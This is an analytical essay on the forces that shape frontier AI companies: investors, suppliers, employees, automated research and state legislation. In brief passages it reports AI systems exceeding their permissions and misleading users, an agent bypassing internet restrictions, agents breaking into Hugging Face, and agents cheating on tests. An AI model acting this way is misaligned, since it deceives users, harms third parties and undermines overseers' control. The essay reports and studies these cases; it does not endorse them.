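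Six months later the companies renegotiated again. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had even considered suing. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes in person. The terms Microsoft published in April 2026 are these:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one.
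- OpenAI can sell on any cloud, though its products normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's own.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress its technology makes.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

A person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the share OpenAI pays is 20% (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, The Irish Times, 2026). The revised deal drops the AGI clause entirely. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," said someone familiar with Microsoft's position. The bargain was commercially reasonable for both companies, but it removed a protection that OpenAI had created for the public's benefit.

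A right to approve releases gives little control if the richer partner can ignore it and carry on as before. Microsoft and OpenAI earlier had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used the unreleased GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

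### Refusing to pay

In September 2017, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its main donors, was arguing with his colleagues about whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. He took the most direct approach and wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about it. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm about a year later and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft that summer.

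The threat delayed the change by perhaps eighteen months. Once Musk had largely stopped giving, OpenAI had to look for other funding, and it found an investor with much more money. A threat to withhold funding is strong only while nobody else will provide it. This weakens the hope that cautious investors will restrain AI companies, because the companies can replace them with less cautious ones.

### Amazon, Google and the chips

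After Anthropic's listing, Amazon owns 14.7% of the company and Google owns 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their non-voting Class N shares turn into voting Class A shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon has no board seat or board observer.

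Anthropic runs on its suppliers' computers and has promised to keep doing so for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) lists its commitments, the largest of which is $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX. Google is due $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Including all other contracts, Anthropic's commitments totalled about $900 billion by the time of its stock market listing, or 13 times its annualised revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Some contracts run until 2045, and about $70 billion falls due within a year.

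A supplier can affect a company that depends on it in several ways without a vote, most simply when there is a shortage. All four of these suppliers have their own AI models, and when chips are scarce they can keep the chips for themselves. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers might favour their own products in pricing or access to computing capacity. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute.

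Anthropic's suppliers also sell Claude. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters calculated that the platforms kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar they collected in 2025. Selling Claude also let them see what Anthropic charges. A provider that wanted to punish Anthropic could make Claude harder for customers to find.

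The bills from suppliers probably matter most for safety. Anthropic has to pay Amazon the full $110 billion by April 2036 even if it uses less. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity it promised, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the monthly charge will be about $3.1 billion (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms). During a six-week delay in training, those charges would come to about $4.3 billion, though Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or do other research. Bills this large still give a company a strong reason to release its next product on time, even if no supplier ever mentions a release date.

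Amazon has tied financing to Anthropic's growth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* describes up to $15 billion that Amazon will release in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Amazon could just as easily make each portion depend on an independent safety evaluation, but the reported terms include no such condition.

This leverage has limits. At the listing price range, each dollar on Anthropic's share price added about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, so Amazon would lose heavily if it withheld chips from Anthropic. Amazon has also built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models, and finding another tenant of that size might take a while. Anthropic spreads its orders among several rival suppliers, though all of them may depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Anthropic names TSMC as a significant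 vulnerability.

There is little public evidence that a supplier has used its position to change a safety decision at Anthropic. Critics have accused the company of lobbying with Amazon's interests in mind. The forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises their claim that Anthropic opposed "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud providers to check who rents their computers. Anthropic may well have opposed them, but that doesn't show that Amazon asked it to. The two companies could have wanted the same thing for separate reasons, or Anthropic could have acted without being asked because it needs Amazon's goodwill.

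### Investors who wanted a seat at the table

Some early investors bought into AI companies because they were afraid of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind in its first years. He has said that he wanted to displace investors who cared less about safety and to voice concerns from the inside. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*.

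Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, bought a seat on OpenAI's board more directly. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI says it ever received, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. The foundation wrote at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research it would fund.

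Investors worried about AI safety argue that somebody was going to fund these companies anyway, so staying away would change nothing. They say that investing lets them hear about problems early and speak to the people in charge. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a further argument from Anthropic, that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so a safety-minded company has to build them.

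Critics reply that the money sped up what these investors feared. A young company with few other sources of funding can do a lot with $30 million or $124 million, and each new competitor adds to the pressure on the others to race. Tallinn partly agreed. In 2023 he praised Anthropic's focus on safety but also described its creation as proliferation, and he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

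DeepMind is a discouraging example for both investors and founders. Google bought it in 2014, which ended the early investors' stakes, and Tallinn lost whatever say his shares had given him. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders later spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google turned them down in 2021.

The seat at OpenAI lasted longer. Karnofsky left in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was starting Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. If she counts as his successor, the grant helped put a critic on the board that later fired Altman. But OpenAI created its for-profit arm and made its first deal with Microsoft while Karnofsky was a director, so his presence did not prevent the company from becoming more commercial, whether or not he tried to.

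Anthropic's early investors funded founders who set up the trust and have since delayed a training run. But those decisions were mostly the founders' own, and Tallinn's round was less than 0.1% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Early dollars are harder to replace than later ones, so that percentage understates their importance, whether their effect was good or bad.

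Stakes also change hands, and a new owner need not share the previous investor's good intentions unless they are written into the company's rules. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried shared many of these worries about AI, provided most of Anthropic's $580 million second funding round in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that year, and when its administrators sold the shares in 2024, the largest buyer was owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund.

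### What the stock market changes

Anthropic's listing weakened investors' threat to stop funding it. The company raised about $120 billion from the offering and related share sales and now has around $250 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. That would cover more than three times the coming year's compute bills. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that Anthropic now relies less on single backers such as Google and Amazon. But Anthropic still needs their chips, and $250 billion is little more than a quarter of what it has promised to spend.

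The new shareholders can't elect a board that would put profits first. They can sell their shares, which fell below the $83 issue price within days. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to reward staff with stock. This matters less when the company has just raised a lot of cash, and a Financial Times analysis cited by Mint suggests that management may not change its priorities much. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the control structure "deviously self-serving" and thought investors should pay much less for shares with so little power.

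Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety commitments could slow it down against rivals. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and says it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in the filing, but it had said in September that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week.

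Anthropic also warns that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can often make a client more careful by charging more for recklessness, but not if they won't insure the risk.

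Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run by six weeks. The delay was modest, but no investor had the votes to prevent it. Investors also lacked the votes to prevent the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Public investors inherited that dispute without having had a say in it.

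The trust may be a weaker safeguard against the founders than it looks. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors directly. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If so, the trust needs the founders' cooperation to get its majority, and the stock market doesn't help it get one.

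Listing gives outsiders more information, since Anthropic must now publish its accounts every quarter and is liable for misleading statements. It also makes it easier for shareholders to sue directors who fail to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. Delaware law allows shareholders of a public benefit corporation to bring such suits only if they own enough stock. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which were worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's last private valuation. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth. Courts give directors a lot of latitude in these cases, so shareholders may have more influence by threatening to sue than by suing.

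Sam Altman has signalled that OpenAI won't go ahead with its own listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### Votes on AI risk

Shareholders of a listed company can also put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. They have mostly used AI proposals to request reports on training data, misinformation or human rights, and very few proposals have dealt with loss of control. Even if a proposal passes, the board normally doesn't have to follow it.

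At Meta, all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. Zuckerberg casts about 61% of the votes, so a proposal he opposes can get at most about 39%. If everyone votes, dividing such a proposal's result by 0.39 gives its support among the other shareholders' votes, so 10% of the total means about 26% of theirs. At Alphabet, where Page and Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes, the same 10% would mean about 20%.

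Microsoft has one vote per share and no controlling founder. In December 2024, about 36% of its shareholder votes favoured a report on the risks of how the company obtains data to train AI. Meta has a controlling founder, so the same level of support among its outside shareholders would have come to 14% of all votes, which a board can dismiss much more easily. Large asset managers cast many of the outside votes, so a few people in their stewardship departments can affect the results more than thousands of small investors can.

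Shareholder proposals have also become harder to get onto the ballot. In November 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that, for the following season, it would stop reviewing most company decisions to exclude them. At Anthropic, proposals would face the same limit as at Meta if the seven founders voted together, and Amazon and Google, the two outside shareholders best placed to put pressure on the company, have no vote.

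## What can researchers and engineers inside the companies change?

The researchers and engineers who build AI models have no vote on whether to release them, but a company can't train or test a model without these employees. They can invent safety methods that their employers adopt. Some supply the evidence for release decisions. They can also protest together, resign, or tell outsiders what they know.

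### How a safety technique became part of ChatGPT

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't easily put into a formula. In one example, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, and the robot learned from those choices.

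The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in much the same way for text. People compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If one answer scores *a* and the other *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the first answer leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two.

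OpenAI's researchers began trying this on language models in 2019. In January 2022 the company made models trained this way the default for its business customers. Human raters preferred answers from one with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Christiano and Amodei had both left OpenAI well before ChatGPT came out, so their method shaped OpenAI's most important product when neither of them had any say there.

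Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes models more likely to answer helpfully. Critics of this kind of research object that RLHF turned a hard-to-control text generator into something millions of people wanted to use, and so helped start the commercial race that safety researchers feared.

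Christiano answered the criticism in January 2023. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study its harder failures, such as what happens when people can no longer tell which answer is better. But if his first argument means that companies would soon have made their chatbots helpful and polite in some other way, RLHF deserves less credit for making chatbots safer as well as less blame for the race.

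Companies adopt safety research most readily when it also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, and none were about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust, research that would do less to attract customers. The count leaves out unpublished work, some of which companies may withhold for good reasons, such as to avoid helping attackers.

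### How capability thresholds became law

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company promises to take stronger precautions. The idea came largely from people outside the companies who had once worked in them. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, and Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluation team, which later became METR. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team then worked out what a company should commit to in advance, specifying which test results would make continuing too dangerous without better protection.

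Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked the evaluators for their help with it. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish similar policies. In September 2025, SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers in California.

Employees had to turn the idea into rules a company could follow. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped draft its framework, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Drafting such rules gives a fairly junior person influence over many later decisions, provided the company keeps them.

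In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

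Sceptics see these frameworks as a respectable way to carry on building. Defenders reply that a public commitment is harder to abandon than a private intention, which is true only up to a point. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it can't control a model's risks, so the people who wrote the pledge could not make their successors keep it.

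### Testing a model and blocking it

Safety staff run tests, recommend safeguards and write the system card, which the company publishes with a model to describe the tests and their results. They normally have no right to stop the release. At OpenAI, Altman or his delegate can stop it, and so can the foundation's safety committee.

The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much an adviser can still achieve. The model was more prone than its predecessor to mislead users and exceed its permissions, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily, according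 to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The testers had a strong case because they could compare the model with an earlier one, and its faults would have annoyed customers as well as worrying safety researchers. OpenAI also had more capable models on the way, so it gave up one product without falling behind its competitors. A company would find it much harder to act on a warning if no customer had ever noticed the danger and the model had no successor ready.

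Robinson's experience at OpenAI was less encouraging. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, then resigned in October 2026 because he thought the company was not taking enough care. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to. It had just done both, but Robinson was complaining about how quickly one launch followed another between such pauses.

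Paul Christiano gained a formal role in OpenAI's release decisions only after leaving the company. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee, where he shares the power to stop a release. He probably would not have gained that power by staying in his old job. He has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

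### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

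The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, permanently sets aside 20 of them for safety, and doubles its total every year. By the fourth year it has 800 units, and the 20 set aside are only 2.5% of the total. A promise of 20% of whatever the company owned each year would have required 160 units by then.

The team published some well-known research, including an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one. But Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never provided the promised fifth of its computing power. Sutskever had already lost his board seat after voting to remove Altman, and he and Leike both announced their departures on 14 May. Three days later, Leike wrote that safety had taken second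 place to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

Leike and Sutskever had a public promise of chips, senior titles and a famous research problem, and for a few months Sutskever also had a vote on the board. They still depended on other executives to release the chips. Outsiders couldn't check whether the chips had arrived, and OpenAI had promised no remedy if it fell short.

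OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). The departures may have hastened the committee's creation, though OpenAI was also about to train a new model. Altman was one of the committee's four leaders, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left it that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). In October 2024 the company disbanded another safety group, which had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for more powerful AI.

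Safety teams have since grown. OpenAI recorded 77% more contributions to safety and alignment research in September 2026 than in January, partly because it hired people and partly because existing staff moved across, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's new monitoring system also took less than 15 minutes to catch an agent that had bypassed its internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. The company paused training on its most capable models afterwards. But contributions measure activity, and neither they nor team size show how often safety staff get the chips they ask for. Anthropic's figure of about 6% for a sample week is far below the 20% that OpenAI once promised, though the two companies may count safety work differently.

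### Pay, silence and the right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed this on 17 May 2024, the day OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

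Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Within a week, OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the ban on criticizing the company. It probably agreed so quickly because the demand was specific and easy to meet, and because the practice looked indefensible to the researchers it was trying to hire.

Thirteen people then asked for more. On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter. They wanted companies to make four commitments:

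- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

None of the leading companies publicly accepted the whole list. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of it law. A frontier developer may not punish or silence an employee who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. The employee needs reasonable grounds but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with directors at least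 quarterly.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might help if the company has broken some other rule. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for telling a newspaper. A safety tester with evidence about one model is therefore much better protected than in 2024, but someone who wants to warn the public that the whole industry is reckless is hardly better off.

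### What letters and resignations achieved in 2025 and 2026

Specific demands have worked better than general warnings. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a federal court a brief arguing that the nonprofit had to keep control of the company. The following month, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control. The former employees deserve some of the credit, but OpenAI's talks with the two attorneys general probably mattered more.

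Two people who left their companies gave more general warnings, and neither company announced any change in response. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left and called the AI race a very risky gamble. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril.

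Staff have also tried to act across companies. In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers not to accept the military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They saw that the Pentagon could play one company off against another. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the terms excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the signatories got some of the limits they wanted, but the companies did not refuse together.

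The largest such appeal came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. The appeal had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

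Bosses and staff were on the same side, and the signatories did not threaten to stop work. They acknowledged that no company's workforce could solve the problem alone, because a company that slowed down would lose ground to its competitors.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested and that his announcement had over 115 million views. Giving up the equity made his warning more believable, since nobody could say he was talking up the value of his shares.

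Some colleagues who stayed also supported him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees are more worried. Both kept their jobs, at least at first, which suggests that current employees can say more than they could at OpenAI in early 2024.

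It is unclear whether Coxon changed what the companies did. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which chief executives increased by calling for a slowdown. But opinion inside the companies was already shifting. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at almost the same time as Coxon resigned. Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Nolan partly credits the July letter for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies also had break-ins to investigate. And on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra.

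Coxon probably made it easier for executives to say in public what some of them already believed. That was a real contribution, and he could hardly have made it from his desk. It's much less clear that he caused any particular pause.

### Do the builders have more power than their bosses?

*Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist for the Brookings think tank in early 2025, argues that people pay too much attention to chief executives and too little to the staff who build AI. His argument starts with supply and demand. One expert told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but few people can advance the frontier, standout researchers earn $5 million or more a year, and new ones take years to train, so losing enough of them could be fatal to a company.

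He adds that staff may use this power for safety. They are closer to the technology than executives are, hear more criticism of it, and have less pride invested in past decisions. Because many people have to cooperate to build a model, a small committed group can influence it.

AI companies have to listen to employees who are hard to replace and can leave. OpenAI's staff showed how strong their position was in 2023, when they got Altman reinstated. Top researchers also still have leverage because they are scarce. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting the structure of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026. In a column on several such departures, Fortune (2026) interpreted his move as a bad sign for Google, since he seemed to be following the better science rather than the money.

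But the most sought-after people are those who make models more capable, and they are not necessarily the ones who worry about safety. The OpenAI staff who got Altman reinstated could threaten to join Microsoft, but an engineer who thinks every frontier company is reckless has no rival she would want to join. If she leaves, her employer loses an internal critic, and her replacement may be more content with how the company operates.

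The article concedes much of this, accepting that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign. It calls for staff to organise, perhaps with an elected representative on the board or a works council that executives must consult. Anthropic's employee shares are a small step in this direction, but no leading company gives its staff a vote on releasing a model.

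Staff and executives often want the same thing, which is a harder problem for the argument. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and those reasons persuade worried engineers as much as worried chief executives. Even if all 1,324 signatories of the July letter had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, they would have made up only about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 staff there. That many people could badly damage the companies by striking, but few would want to if they thought the work would just move to a competitor.

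Researchers and engineers can make a company unable to function, a power their bosses lack. They have rarely used it to make a model safer, and chief executives still make most of the ordinary decisions.

### What happens when AI does the research

Staff have leverage only while companies need them. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

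Success rates differ widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for serving models to users. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every core idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had no confidence that humans would keep their lead for long.

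At first this may make the remaining researchers more powerful, because each directs far more work, but it weakens the workforce as a whole. A threat by 700 people to leave carries less weight if a company can carry on with 200 and a large supply of agents. Agents also undermine the Brookings point about many hands, because a manager can give them a job that an engineer objects to.

Safety researchers may face the same competition. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and started again, for up to 48 hours.

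The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved honestly in 40% of test cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method scored (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 75%. The agents faced three to five tests for each fault and had to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean is zero if any result is zero, so they couldn't succeed by doing very well on two tests and ignoring a third.

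Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

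The organisers acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic also found attempts to cheat in 39 of roughly 1,600 agent transcripts. But in a further trial, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one and closed 65% of its safety gap. The finished version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Agents like these could soon do much of safety engineers' work on faults that someone has already defined and built a test for.

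Somebody still has to choose which faults to look for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a promising safety proposal from a poor one. Researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the scorers were confident and one proposal was clearly ahead. *TASTE* estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with the scorers' verdict 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that their results could have been due to chance.

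This result is less favorable to humans than it looks. Before the discussion stage and without the filter for clear cases, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The test's correct answers are also just what experienced people preferred, since nobody carried out the projects to see which worked. And Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

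Poor judgement matters more when agents produce research faster than people can check it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerously misaligned model was safe, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. Experienced researchers who can find such mistakes therefore become more valuable to the public. But an employer who looks only at test scores and wage costs may value them less, and their influence over a release depends on the employer.

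## Which politicians, officials and judges can change what the companies do?

A law binds competing companies, while an engineer who resigns can change one company at most. That matters because staff and chief executives alike say they can't slow down alone. Although passing a law takes many votes, several of the most important public decisions about AI since 2024 have depended on one governor, one attorney general or a couple of judges.

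### Two governors and three bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a bill to make frontier developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it. After Wiener amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

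Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, while a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

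Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By then Wiener knew roughly what the governor would accept, and he built SB 53 around those recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

New York's governor can change a bill more directly, by offering to sign it on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who used to work at the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul made her signature conditional on amendments that December, and the resulting law is much closer to California's than to the bill the legislature had passed.

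| Bill | Bars dangerous releases? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training |
| SB 53, signed | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, after Hochul's changes | No | 72 hours | $1 million |

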